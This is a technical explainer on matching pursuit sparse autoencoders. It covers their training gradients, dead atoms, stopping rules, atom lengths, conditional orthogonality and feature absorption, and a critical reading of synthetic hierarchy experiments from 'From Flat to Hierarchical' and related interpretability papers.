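Picking an atom is a discrete choice, which might seem to rule out gradient descent. But once the picks are known, everything else in the encoder is smooth. The last residual is

$$r_T = \big(I - D_{j_T} D_{j_T}^\top\big) \cdots \big(I - D_{j_1} D_{j_1}^\top\big)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}) ,$$

and automatic differentiation can compute its gradient with respect to every chosen atom and the offset. The choices themselves contribute nothing. A small enough change to the dictionary leaves the winner of each step the same, except at an exact tie, so the derivative of the choice is zero. Backpropagation therefore treats the picks as fixed and adjusts the atoms that won. TopK SAEs handle their selection in the same way.

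For the last atom picked, provided the encoder did not also pick it earlier, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \|r_T\|_2^2}{\partial D_{j_T}} = -2\, c_T\, r_T .$$

Gradient descent moves the last atom picked towards the remaining error, and moves it further if its coefficient was large. Atoms picked earlier have a more complicated gradient, because changing them also changes the residual that later atoms are fitted to.

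This update can move an atom away from the true feature. In the two-atom example, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $2d_1 + d_2$. After two picks the residual is $(-0.384, 0.288)$, so the update turns $d_2$ towards $(0, 1)$, the direction left after the encoder subtracts $d_1$. The dictionary was already correct, but with only two picks, a wrong $d_2$ gives a lower error on this activation. Activations that contain only the second feature turn $d_2$ back towards $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the learned direction depends on how often each case occurs.

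The gradient also doesn't account for updates that change which atoms are picked. If an early pick changes, all later picks start from a different residual, and the error can jump. Many steps alone don't make the gradients explode, because each factor $I - D_j D_j^\top$ is a projection when the atom has length one, and a projection never lengthens a vector. *From Flat to Hierarchical* still clips the gradient norm at 1 in its synthetic and language-model experiments.

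### Atoms that never win

An atom that the encoder never picks gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and may stay unused for the rest of training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* counters this in its image experiments by adding $10^{-5}$ to the score of any atom that did not fire in a batch.

Overcomplete, an open-source SAE library, takes a different approach. Its documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)*, strongly recommends an auxiliary loss. The example code finds atoms whose largest coefficient in the batch is below 0.01. If there are more than ten, it scores them against the final residuals and subtracts 0.01 times their mean score from the loss. This pulls the unused atoms towards the average residual of the batch. The pull is the same for all of them, so any differences between them must come from something else, such as starting in different directions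 or being selected for different inputs once they begin to fire.

Overcomplete can also apply dropout during training only, hiding each atom with some probability at each step. When the best atom is hidden, another is chosen and gets a gradient, so dropout may help keep more of the dictionary in use.

It is unclear how often these measures are necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on Gemma-2-2B using only the squared error, and no atoms were dead, though much larger dictionaries might have some.

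Other terms in the loss can serve other purposes, because gradients also pass through the coefficients in the code. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, train MP-SAEs on models that map images and their captions into one shared space. They add a term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z^{(d)} Z^{(d')\top}\big) ,$$

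where $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and each row of $Z^{(d)}$ and $Z^{(d')}$ is the code of an image or of its caption, scaled to length one. The trace adds up the cosine similarities of matching pairs, so the term rewards the SAE for describing an image and its caption with the same atoms. They give it a weight of only about $10^{-4}$, to avoid harming the reconstruction.

### When to stop

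The printed algorithm and Overcomplete both run for a fixed number of steps. This static variant gives every input the same budget, as TopK does, although picking the same atom more than once can lower the L0.

For its synthetic experiments, *From Flat to Hierarchical* lets the number of steps vary. The encoder continues until the residual is shorter than 0.05 or the set of chosen atoms stops changing. Features in that data have an average coefficient of 1.5, so the threshold is about 3% of a typical feature. The other SAEs in the comparison were given the true average L0 of 1.36 as a target, but the MP-SAE had no sparsity target. Stopping at a threshold works well on artificial data, where a few atoms can explain an activation completely. Real activations are not exactly sparse, so the threshold largely determines their L0. The threshold also has to suit the scale of the activations. In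 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, 0.05 would be less than 0.2% of the average activation's length.

A residual threshold also weakens the connection between the loss and dictionary quality. Any input that reaches the threshold ends with an error just below it, even if the dictionary is poor. A better dictionary reaches the threshold in fewer picks, which the squared error does not measure.

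Stopping when the set of atoms no longer changes prevents endless loops on residuals that the encoder can't reduce, but it can also cut off useful corrections. In the two-atom example, the third pick under the absolute-value rule returns to $d_1$ to correct its coefficient. This leaves the set unchanged, so the search ends with a residual of length 0.288 or more. The synthetic data in *From Flat to Hierarchical* did not reveal this problem. At most two features were active at once, a parent and its child, and their directions were orthogonal, so the coefficients of atoms that matched them would need no correction.

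SAELens, the library that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend for their benchmark, can stop matching pursuit when the residual falls below a threshold, when an atom repeats, or when a maximum number of steps is reached. The static variant uses only the step limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose it because early stopping complicates training and has not been shown to improve results. The static variant also has a more predictable running time, since each extra step scores the whole dictionary again.

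### Repeated picks and negative scores

When the encoder picks an atom again, it has to add the new coefficient to the old one. If the code stored only the latest coefficient, the third pick in the two-atom example would leave $d_1$ with a coefficient of −0.384 instead of 2.216, and $Dz + b_{\text{pre}}$ would no longer match the reconstruction the encoder built step by step.

The encoder can make that correction only if it can pick atoms with negative scores. The absolute-value rule, which MathWorks also gives in its matching pursuit documentation, allows this. With the signed rule, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give, the residual in the example stops shrinking after two picks, at a length of 0.48.

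The signed rule can also choose the wrong first atom. For the activation $-d_1$, the scores are −1 for $d_1$ and −0.6 for $d_2$. The signed rule picks $d_2$ because −0.6 is larger, then stalls with a residual of length 0.8. The absolute-value rule picks $d_1$ and reconstructs the activation exactly in one step, with a coefficient of −1.

Under either rule, the residual after each step is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, and its energy falls. These properties don't depend on which atom the encoder chooses. Only the convergence theorem requires the encoder to choose atoms by absolute value.

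The signed rule makes the code easier to interpret. It selects a negative coefficient only when every atom scores below zero, which is unlikely in a large dictionary, so almost all coefficients are positive and an atom is either present or absent. Much of the surrounding software relies on positive coefficients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count an atom as firing only if its coefficient is above zero, and Overcomplete's example loss would treat an atom with only negative coefficients as dead. Anyone who switches to the absolute-value rule also has to decide what a negative coefficient means, for example on an atom that represents "dog".

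### Atoms that are not of length one

The guarantees also assume that every atom has length one. Suppose an atom has length $n$ and points along the unit vector $u$, and let $s = u^\top r$ be the length of the residual's projection onto $u$. The coefficient is then $ns$, and the encoder subtracts $n^2 s\,u$ from the residual, leaving a share $1 - n^2$ of the projection. At $n = 0.9$ this is 19% of the projection, or 3.6% of its energy. The residual is then not orthogonal to the atom, and the encoder may have to pick the atom again to remove the rest. If the search stops at the first repeated atom, the encoder may never recover the remaining 19%.

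An atom with norm $n > 1$ subtracts too much. The error still falls if $n < \sqrt{2}$, but the atom's next score is negative, so the signed rule can't easily correct the excess.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* requires atoms of length one in its proofs, but its image experiments only limit their length to at most one. The reference code does not enforce unit length during training. SAELens doesn't either, though it initializes the atoms at unit length. In the lower-L0 MP-SAEs trained with SAELens on Gemma-2-2B, the atoms' lengths fell below one.

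Shorter atoms can give a lower loss when their directions overlap. With a single pick, the error for an activation with zero offset is $\|x\|_2^2 - s^2(2n^2 - n^4)$, which is lowest at length $n = 1$. With more picks, length one is not always best. In the two-atom example, the first pick subtracts 2.6 times $d_1$, but the activation contains only 2 times $d_1$. If $d_1$ is shortened to length 0.877, the encoder still picks it first but subtracts 2 times the original $d_1$. This leaves $d_2$ as the residual, and the second pick reduces it to zero. Starting from length one, gradient descent on this activation would shorten $d_1$.

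The shorter atom does worse on an activation that contains only the direction of $d_1$, because the first pick now leaves 23% of it behind. The learned length has to work across all inputs. This could explain the short atoms on Gemma-2-2B, but they could also lower the error in a way that has little to do with the model's features.

If all atoms have the same length $n < 1$, the encoder is equivalent to matching pursuit with shrinkage, where $n^2$ is the fraction subtracted, and has the same better worst-case rate. Unequal lengths cause more trouble because they also affect selection. The encoder can pick a long atom over a shorter one that fits the residual better. Rescaling every atom to length one after each update prevents both the shrinkage and the selection errors.

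Refitting the coefficients also corrects the amount subtracted, because an atom that is too short gets a larger coefficient. The Kempner Institute's *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit SAE (OMPSAE)* documents an Overcomplete variant that uses OMP and restricts its least-squares refit to non-negative coefficients. The refit happens after the atom is chosen, so long atoms still have an advantage in selection. The refit also adds an inner loop to every step, with ten iterations by default.

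## What is conditional orthogonality, and does greedy selection produce it?

Matching pursuit treats all atoms alike, so the claim that it favours hierarchies has to rest on how the atoms are arranged. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls the relevant arrangement conditional orthogonality. Give every atom $i$ a level $\ell(i)$ in a hierarchy, for example level 1 for "animal" and level 2 for "mammal". The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

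$$D_i^\top D_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j) .$$

Atoms on the same level may overlap by any amount.

The linear representation hypothesis instead limits every overlap, requiring $|D_i^\top D_j| \le \varepsilon$ for all pairs. Conditional orthogonality neither implies this limit nor follows from it, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes it as a relaxation of the limit. It is looser within a level, where two atoms may overlap by 0.9, and stricter between levels, where the overlap must be exactly zero. Atoms on different levels must therefore lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, whose dimensions can add up to at most $m$. If the atoms of one level span 700 of 768 dimensions, all the other levels have to share the remaining 68. Superposition fits in more features by allowing small overlaps, which conditional orthogonality rules out between levels.

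The definition also depends on levels that someone must supply, because any dictionary satisfies it if every atom is on the same level. Inferring the levels from the atoms does not help, since any two atoms that overlap must share a level, and nearly every pair in a large learned dictionary overlaps slightly. A real test therefore needs a hierarchy known in advance and some tolerance for small overlaps. The definition does not require one level to be above another. A dictionary whose colour atoms are all orthogonal to its shape atoms is conditionally orthogonal with two levels, though colour is not the parent of shape.

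### The result behind the definition

*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents its definition as a paraphrase of one by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word $y$ is proportional to $\exp(l(x)^\top g(y))$. Here $l(x)$ represents the context $x$ and $g(y)$ represents the word. They look for a vector $\bar l_{\text{animal}}$ that makes animal words more likely when added to $l(x)$ and changes nothing else. Adding $\alpha$ times this vector multiplies the odds between two words by

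$$\exp\!\big(\alpha\, \bar l_{\text{animal}}^\top (g(y_1) - g(y_2))\big) .$$

If both words are animals, their odds should stay the same, so $\bar l_{\text{animal}}$ has to be orthogonal to the difference between them.

The theorem on hierarchies has a similar form. In slides on the same paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give the example

$$\bar l_{\text{animal}} \perp \bar l_{\text{mammal}} - \bar l_{\text{animal}} .$$

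The child's vector (mammal) is the sum of the parent's vector (animal) and a refinement orthogonal to the parent. The child's vector is therefore not orthogonal to the parent's, and their inner product is $\bar l_{\text{animal}}^\top \bar l_{\text{mammal}} = \|\bar l_{\text{animal}}\|_2^2$. If the refinement is as long as the parent's vector, the cosine between parent and child is 0.71.

Conditional orthogonality therefore matches this theorem only if the lower atoms represent refinements, such as whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. For a parent direction $a$ and an orthogonal refinement $b$, the theorem's vector for the child is $a + b$. Apart from its length, this is the same combined atom that counts as feature absorption in an SAE. Whether this atom is an error depends on whether the SAE is supposed to find the child concept or the refinement. In either case, the absorbed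 dictionary has a practical fault, because its parent atom does not fire on the child.

The theorem also uses a different inner product from the MP-SAE. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, give the explicit version that Park and colleagues use, which first rescales the model's original word vectors $\gamma(y)$:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big) .$$

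Suppose the word vectors vary twice as much along the first axis as along the second. Rescaling the axes to even out this variation turns $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.6, into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are orthogonal. An MP-SAE scores its atoms with the ordinary inner product, so vectors that are orthogonal in Park and colleagues' sense may not be orthogonal to the SAE. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues' method covers only single-token concepts, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, and only the layer that produces the output. SAEs, however, often read activations from the middle of a model.

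The evidence for the theorem in real models is also disputed. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, taking the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Golechha and colleagues object that the predicted orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and can appear where it should not. Park agreed that the first experiments lacked baselines and added some. When a random concept replaces the true parent, the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector is no longer zero. This is expected because if a random parent $w$ is orthogonal to the child $z$ and equally long, the cosine between $w$ and $z - w$ is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore does not explain the result.

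But nested groups of words might produce this orthogonality. Choe and colleagues also predict that a category's vector has the same inner product, $\|\bar l\|_2^2$, with every word in the category. If that holds for "animal", and the "mammal" vector is a weighted average of mammal words, the orthogonality follows because every mammal word is also an animal word. The same would be true of nested groups of unrelated words. The random-parent baseline can't detect this, because a random parent does not contain the child's words.

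*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a middle position, concluding that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words, successive principal components separate WordNet categories from broad to specific. The same pattern appears in large language models.

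### From the residual to the atoms

Even if a network's features are conditionally orthogonal, the MP-SAE still has to find them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that its encoder promotes the property because each residual is orthogonal to the atom just picked. That fact constrains the residual, but the next atom can still overlap with the last one. Suppose the last pick was $D_j$, and another atom $D_k$ overlaps with it by $\mu$. Since $D_j$ scores zero on the residual $r$,

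$$|D_k^\top r| = |(D_k - \mu D_j)^\top r| \le \sqrt{1 - \mu^2}\; \|r\|_2 .$$

Overlap with the last pick lowers the highest score an atom can reach. An overlap of 0.3 lowers it by less than 5%, and an overlap of 0.6 lowers it by 20%. The reduction is large only for near-duplicates, such as an atom with an overlap of 0.95, whose score can be at most 31% of the residual's length. In the earlier two-atom example, the encoder picks $d_1$ and then $d_2$, even though they overlap by 0.6.

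The residual can also regain a component along earlier picks. After step $T$, the atom picked at step $s$ has the score

$$D_{j_s}^\top r_T = -\sum_{t=s+1}^{T} c_t\, D_{j_s}^\top D_{j_t} .$$

This is zero only if later picks do not overlap with the earlier one, or if their contributions cancel. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that plain matching pursuit enforces orthogonality only to the last pick, but reports that in practice residuals are "often nearly orthogonal to all previously selected directions". The paper gives no figures for this. If it measured raw inner products, they would shrink simply because the residual gets shorter. Even small cosines would need to be compared with those of random directions, which are also nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

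Even a residual orthogonal to every atom already picked would not make the atoms orthogonal to each other. OMP guarantees such a residual, but it reconstructs the two-atom example exactly using atoms that overlap by 0.6.

Matching pursuit also doesn't distinguish between levels. It penalizes overlap between any atoms it might use for the same input, whether they are siblings or parent and child, while conditional orthogonality restricts only atoms on different levels. This difference doesn't matter if siblings never occur together, as in the synthetic tree on which *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the MP-SAE. But when a sentence involves both a dog and a cat, the encoder may need two overlapping atoms from the same level, which the penalty discourages. The paper lists categorical structure among the settings that its method may not suit.

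The implication does hold in the other direction. Suppose the dictionary is conditionally orthogonal and each input contains at most one atom per level, with a positive coefficient. An atom's score then depends only on the active atom at its own level. The active atom's score equals its coefficient, and its siblings score less because their overlap with it is below one. The highest-scoring atom overall is therefore present in the input. Subtracting its contribution sets the scores of its whole level to zero and leaves the other levels unchanged, so matching pursuit recovers the exact code in as many picks as there are active atoms, however similar the siblings are. A TopK encoder with $W = D$ can fail here, since a similar sibling can outscore a weaker active atom from another level.

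The encoder still does not necessarily pick parents before children, because it starts with the largest coefficient. In the synthetic tree, parents and children draw their coefficients from the same distribution, so when both are present, a correct encoder picks the child first about half the time.

### How training can make atoms orthogonal

The claim has better support for training, which changes the atoms, than for selection, which does not. In the two-atom example, training with two picks turns $d_2$ towards $(0, 1)$, and only activations that contain the second feature alone turn it back. No such activations exist if $d_2$ is a child that occurs only with its parent $d_1$. With $(0, 1)$ in place of $d_2$, two picks reconstruct every mixture of the two features exactly, and activations with the parent alone still need only $d_1$. Minimising squared error therefore favours a child atom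 orthogonal to its parent.

An MP-SAE could plausibly learn refinements like those in Park and colleagues' theorem this way. But the true directions in this example overlap by 0.6, so the learned orthogonality comes from the training objective and a limited number of picks. Orthogonal parent and child atoms in a trained MP-SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the network represents the two features orthogonally. The parent's coefficient on the activation $2d_1 + d_2$ also increases from 2 to 2.6, because it now includes the child's component in the parent's direction.

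### Overlap in trained dictionaries

Both papers on the MP-SAE use the Babel function to measure overlap between atoms. The function gives the largest total overlap between one atom and $r$ others. They compute it for the whole dictionary and for the atoms used together for an input, and report the results as curves.

Costa and colleagues compared dictionaries of 1,000 atoms on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a target of ten atoms per image. The MP-SAE's full dictionary had a higher Babel function than those of the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but the Babel function of the atoms it used together was lower. Among the one-pass SAEs, those with more overlap across the full dictionary also had more overlap among the atoms they used together. ReLU had the most overlap on both measures and TopK the least.

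The same pattern appeared in four pretrained image models, DINOv2, ViT, CLIP and SigLIP. The SAEs took final-layer activations as input and had 25 times as many atoms as input dimensions. One sentence in Costa and colleagues' appendix reverses the result, but the figure caption and main text agree with *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

The Babel function takes a maximum, so a single group of similar atoms can determine the whole curve. *From Flat to Hierarchical* therefore also plots the inner products of all pairs of atoms in the image dictionaries. These form a sharp peak at zero for standard SAEs but are spread more widely for the MP-SAE. Many of the MP-SAE's inner products are clearly nonzero, so the overlap is not limited to a few unusual atoms.

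The paper's language experiment compared ReLU, TopK and MP-SAEs on activations from the middle of a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. It found the same pattern, with Babel values in a similar range. However, these SAEs were probably not very sparse. They used about 100 atoms per input, and their dictionaries had only four times as many atoms as dimensions. The model has about a million parameters, and a standard transformer block has roughly $12m^2$ weights for $m$-dimensional activations, so the activations probably have fewer than 150 dimensions and the dictionary fewer than 600 atoms. Each input would then use at least a sixth of the dictionary.

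Subtraction alone could explain much of the lower overlap among atoms used together. Once matching pursuit has subtracted an atom's contribution from the residual, it is unlikely to pick a near-duplicate, whereas TopK can keep both. This would also happen with clusters of random directions that have no hierarchy. Costa and colleagues say that stepwise orthogonality helps explain the trend. Running both encoders on the same dictionary would separate the effect of selection from that of training, but neither paper reports this comparison.

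Atom length may also affect the results. The Babel function assumes atoms of length one, but the image experiments only cap their length at one. Unless the atoms were rescaled before the measurement, shorter atoms would appear to overlap less.

The higher overlap across the whole dictionary must come from training. It shows that the MP-SAE can learn and use similar atoms, which one-pass encoders tend to avoid. But the similar atoms may not be siblings, and atoms on different levels may not be orthogonal. A flat dictionary would produce the same curves if it had groups of near-synonyms and used only one from each group at a time. Finding a hierarchy would require labeling the atoms, for instance with WordNet categories, and comparing the overlap between parents and children with the overlap between siblings.

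### Features that a linear map cannot read

*From Flat to Hierarchical* makes a second claim for its encoder, that it can find "nonlinearly accessible" features. The argument writes the activation as a series of projections,

$$x = \varphi(r_0) + \varphi(r_1) + \dots + \varphi(r_{T-1}) + r_T , \qquad r_0 = x ,$$

where $\varphi$ projects the residual onto the atom selected at that step and the offset is left out. Each projection is linear in its residual, but the later residuals depend nonlinearly on $x$ through the earlier picks.

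This is true of the encoder, but it doesn't show that the features need such an encoder. In the two-atom example, if $d_1$ comes first, the coefficient of $d_2$ is

$$c_2 = d_2^\top (x - d_1 d_1^\top x) = (0,\ 0.8)\, x .$$

If $d_2$ comes first, its coefficient is $(0.6,\ 0.8)\,x$. The encoder therefore switches between two linear formulas, depending on which atom comes first. The feature is linearly accessible, because a single linear map with weights $(0, 1.25)$ always gives the true coefficient of $d_2$. Two steps of matching pursuit estimate that coefficient less accurately than this map does.

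Under superposition no linear map can undo $D$, but the network may still combine its features by addition, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges. "Nonlinearly accessible" therefore describes how hard a feature is to read, not how the network stores it. To show that a particular concept is nonlinearly accessible, one would need to show that an MP-SAE atom detects it and that a linear classifier trained on the raw activations does not.

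The paper connects this claim to the "dark matter" of SAEs, the part of the activations that they leave unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts an SAE's error from the activation, and defined the nonlinear error as the share of variance that remains unexplained when the prediction is added to the reconstruction:

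$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big) .$$

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew when L0 was held fixed.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* takes this work to have identified features that linear encoders can't recover, and treats the MP-SAE's higher variance explained at a given L0 as indirect evidence that the MP-SAE captures some of them. But Engels and colleagues found signs that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error does. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well, and found less interpretable features, than one trained on the linear error. The nonlinear error still raised the language model's prediction loss in proportion to the error's size. Some of this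 error may come from the encoder itself, because a one-pass encoder that selects the wrong atoms makes errors that are nonlinear in $x$ even if every feature is a simple direction.

Engels and colleagues also tried a greedy encoder, keeping the dictionaries of existing SAEs and computing the codes with gradient pursuit. Gradient pursuit picks atoms against the residual, as matching pursuit does, but adjusts all the chosen coefficients after each pick. This increased the variance explained but reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced that error more. These results are evidence against the idea that better selection alone recovers the dark matter. A dictionary trained with a greedy encoder might still do better, but neither paper on the MP-SAE measures its nonlinear error.

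## Does it recover parent and child features when the true hierarchy is known?

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers test what an SAE recovers on artificial activations built from features they chose. The main such test of the MP-SAE, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, uses a small tree of 20 features. The tree is adapted from one that Bussmann and colleagues built to demonstrate Matryoshka SAEs. On the original tree, an ordinary ReLU SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered all the features with only small errors.

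### The tree

The tree has eleven top-level features, three of which are parents with three children each. This makes 20 features in all, each a unit vector in 20 dimensions. Every input contains exactly one top-level feature. Each parent appears in 20% of inputs, and each of the eight childless features appears in 5%. When a parent is present, each of its children appears with probability 0.2, and no two appear together. As a result, 36% of inputs contain a parent and one child, and the other 64% contain a single feature, so the average L0 is 1.36.

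Every active feature gets its own coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The input is the weighted sum of the active directions, without noise.

The directions start out orthogonal. To make siblings overlap, the experiment mixes each direction with those of its siblings,

$$D_i \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,D_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} D_j ,$$

and rescales the result to length one. The sum runs over features with the same parent, and the eleven top-level features count as siblings of each other. The detailed results cover sibling overlaps of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Parents stay exactly orthogonal to their children at every setting, so the true dictionary is always conditionally orthogonal.

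Four SAEs were trained on 15,000 batches of 200 inputs. The ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs used an L1 penalty, which was adjusted until their L0 matched the true value of 1.36. BatchTopK started with three atoms per input and dropped to 1.36 after 1,000 batches. The MP-SAE's sparsity was controlled only by its stopping rule, which used a residual threshold of 0.05.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* scores the learned dictionaries with two errors and reports the median of ten runs. The flat error measures how far the overlaps between siblings are from their true values. The hierarchical error measures overlap between atoms on different levels, which should be zero. Both errors depend only on the angles between learned atoms, and a rotated copy of the true dictionary could score perfectly, so the paper also compares the atoms with the true features and the codes with the true codes.

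### What each autoencoder recovered

| Sibling overlap | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb their parents | Avoids absorption in some runs, with negative overlaps between siblings | Exact dictionary and codes |
| 0.3 | Absorption remains, sibling overlap partly captured | Inconsistent, sibling overlap mostly lost | Exact dictionary and codes |
| 0.6 | Sibling overlap partly captured, best among the children | Sibling overlap lost | Hierarchy kept, sibling overlap partly captured |
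| 0.9 | Some similarity among the children captured | Degraded | Hierarchy kept, sibling overlap lost |

The MP-SAE was the only one of the four to recover both kinds of structure, and its recovery was exact at the two lower overlaps. Matryoshka had a low hierarchical error and a high flat error. ReLU and BatchTopK showed the opposite pattern.

At an overlap of 0, ReLU and BatchTopK usually activated the right atoms but gave the parent too small a coefficient whenever a child was present. This failure is milder than the one Chanin and colleagues described, in which the parent atom does not fire, but a parent atom that fires too weakly is still an unreliable detector.

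The flat error may make these two SAEs look better than they are when siblings overlap strongly. Suppose two siblings overlap by $\mu$, and each of their atoms has absorbed an equal share of the parent direction. The atoms then overlap by $(1+\mu)/2$. At $\mu = 0$ this is 0.5, far from the true overlap, but at $\mu = 0.9$ it is 0.95, which is close. An SAE can therefore get the similarity of siblings nearly right because it has absorbed their parent.

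Matryoshka's results were less reliable than on Bussmann and colleagues' tree. With orthogonal siblings, two of the four runs shown in *From Flat to Hierarchical* failed. The variable coefficients may have made the task harder, since features in the earlier tree were simply present or absent. The Matryoshka loss is a plausible cause of the negative overlaps. When a short prefix contains the parent atom but not the child atoms, the parent atom has to reconstruct everything alone, and its best direction is roughly the parent plus 0.2 times each child. Each child atom then has to add its own direction and subtract some of its siblings'. If this correction were complete, the atoms for two orthogonal siblings would overlap by −0.39.

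### When greedy selection prefers a composite atom

Choosing atoms one at a time might prevent absorption, as the tree results suggest, but this depends on how many atoms the encoder may use and how much the coefficients vary. A calculation with three atoms shows this. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be orthogonal unit vectors in the parent and child directions. The composite atom is $\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$.

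As in the "Lily" example, greedy selection picks the composite atom for the activation $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, which leaves no residual. If the encoder can pick only one atom for this pair, a dictionary with the composite gives a lower error, so training favors absorption.

Now let the strengths vary, so that the activation is $u\,\mathbf{p} + v\,\mathbf{c}$. The composite scores $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and wins the first pick unless one strength is more than 2.41 times the other. Subtracting it leaves

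$$\frac{u - v}{2}\,(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) ,$$

a residual of length $|u-v|/\sqrt{2}$. When $u$ and $v$ are independent with the same mean and a standard deviation of $s$, the root-mean-square length of this residual is exactly $s$. On the tree that is 0.25, whereas the whole activation has a length of about 2.1.

Suppose training has to choose between two dictionaries, one with atoms $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ and one with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{a}$. Both have the same size, and both reconstruct the parent perfectly when it appears alone. Their mean squared errors on inputs with parent and child differ as follows, for the signed selection rule and coefficients with a mean of 1.5:

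| Picks allowed | Strengths | Error with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | Error with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Independent, $s = 0.25$ | 1.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Constant | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Independent, $s = 0.25$ | 0 | 0.05 |

The composite reconstructs far better than the true pair with one pick, but slightly worse with two if the strengths vary. If the child's strength were always proportional to the parent's, a suitable composite would exactly reconstruct every input that contains the child, and the true pair would not reconstruct better with any number of picks.

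The stopping threshold matters in the same way. At the tree's threshold of 0.05, one composite atom is enough on only 16% of the inputs with a parent and child, so the encoder must pick more atoms on the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, one composite atom would be enough on about 95% of them, and training would do little to separate the two features. Greedy selection is most likely to resist absorption when the encoder can pick at least as many atoms as there are features present, and when the threshold is smaller than the natural variation in the features' strengths.

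On a real model, a fixed number of picks per activation may well be lower than the number of features present. Each atom that combines features then frees a pick for another feature. The tree result therefore need not carry over to language models. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found more absorption in MP-SAEs than in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, even though the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best.

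### Why one-pass training does not rule out the composite

The same atoms show why ReLU and BatchTopK learned weak parents on the tree. A one-pass encoder with separately learned weights can use the exact decomposition

$$u\,\mathbf{p} + v\,\mathbf{c} = (u - v)\,\mathbf{p} + \sqrt{2}\,v\,\mathbf{a} .$$

The coefficients on the right add up to $u + 0.41v$, compared with $u + v$ for the true atoms, so an L1 penalty favours the composite even when the number of active atoms stays the same. But when the child is stronger than the parent, as it is on half of these inputs, the parent's coefficient would have to be negative, which ReLU cannot output. Tilting the child atom only part of the way towards the parent avoids most of these cases and leaves the parent atom active with a reduced coefficient, as seen in the experiment.

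BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but its loss also does little to discourage such a tilt. As long as the parent's coefficient stays positive, a tilted child atom reconstructs the activation exactly with the same number of atoms, so the loss is the same with or without the tilt.

Plain matching pursuit can recover the true child direction because it never refits its coefficients jointly. If the child atom is tilted 10° towards the parent and both features have strength 1.5, the encoder picks the tilted atom, then the parent, and leaves a residual of length 0.21. The next pick would have to be an atom already in the code, so the tree experiment's rule ends the search. Training can reduce the remaining error by turning the child atom back towards the true direction.

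OMP would lose this advantage because its least-squares refit reconstructs the activation exactly from any two atoms in the plane. Plain matching pursuit has no such refit, which slows its convergence but helps it find orthogonal parents and children.

With equal strengths, the error grows with the tilt only up to 22.5°, then falls back to zero at 45°, where the child atom has become the composite. When strengths vary, some error remains at the composite, but the composite can still be a local minimum, and gradient descent could settle there if an atom starts close enough. The MP-SAE runs on the tree evidently avoided this at low overlaps, but a larger dictionary with many features that occur together has many more such minima.

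### What makes the tree favourable

The tree has as many dimensions as features, and all its directions are linearly independent, so there is no superposition and a single linear map could recover every coefficient. The one-pass SAEs' encoders were capable of this, so their absorption on the tree came from training and the choice of loss. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that sequential encoding can recover features that one pass cannot. By comparison, the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has more than 21 features per dimension.

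The dictionary also has enough atoms for all 20 features. In a real model, nobody knows how many features there are, and an SAE with too few atoms has to merge or drop some of them. An SAE with spare atoms could learn $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and the composite. Greedy selection would then nearly always choose the composite first, even though the true atoms are available.

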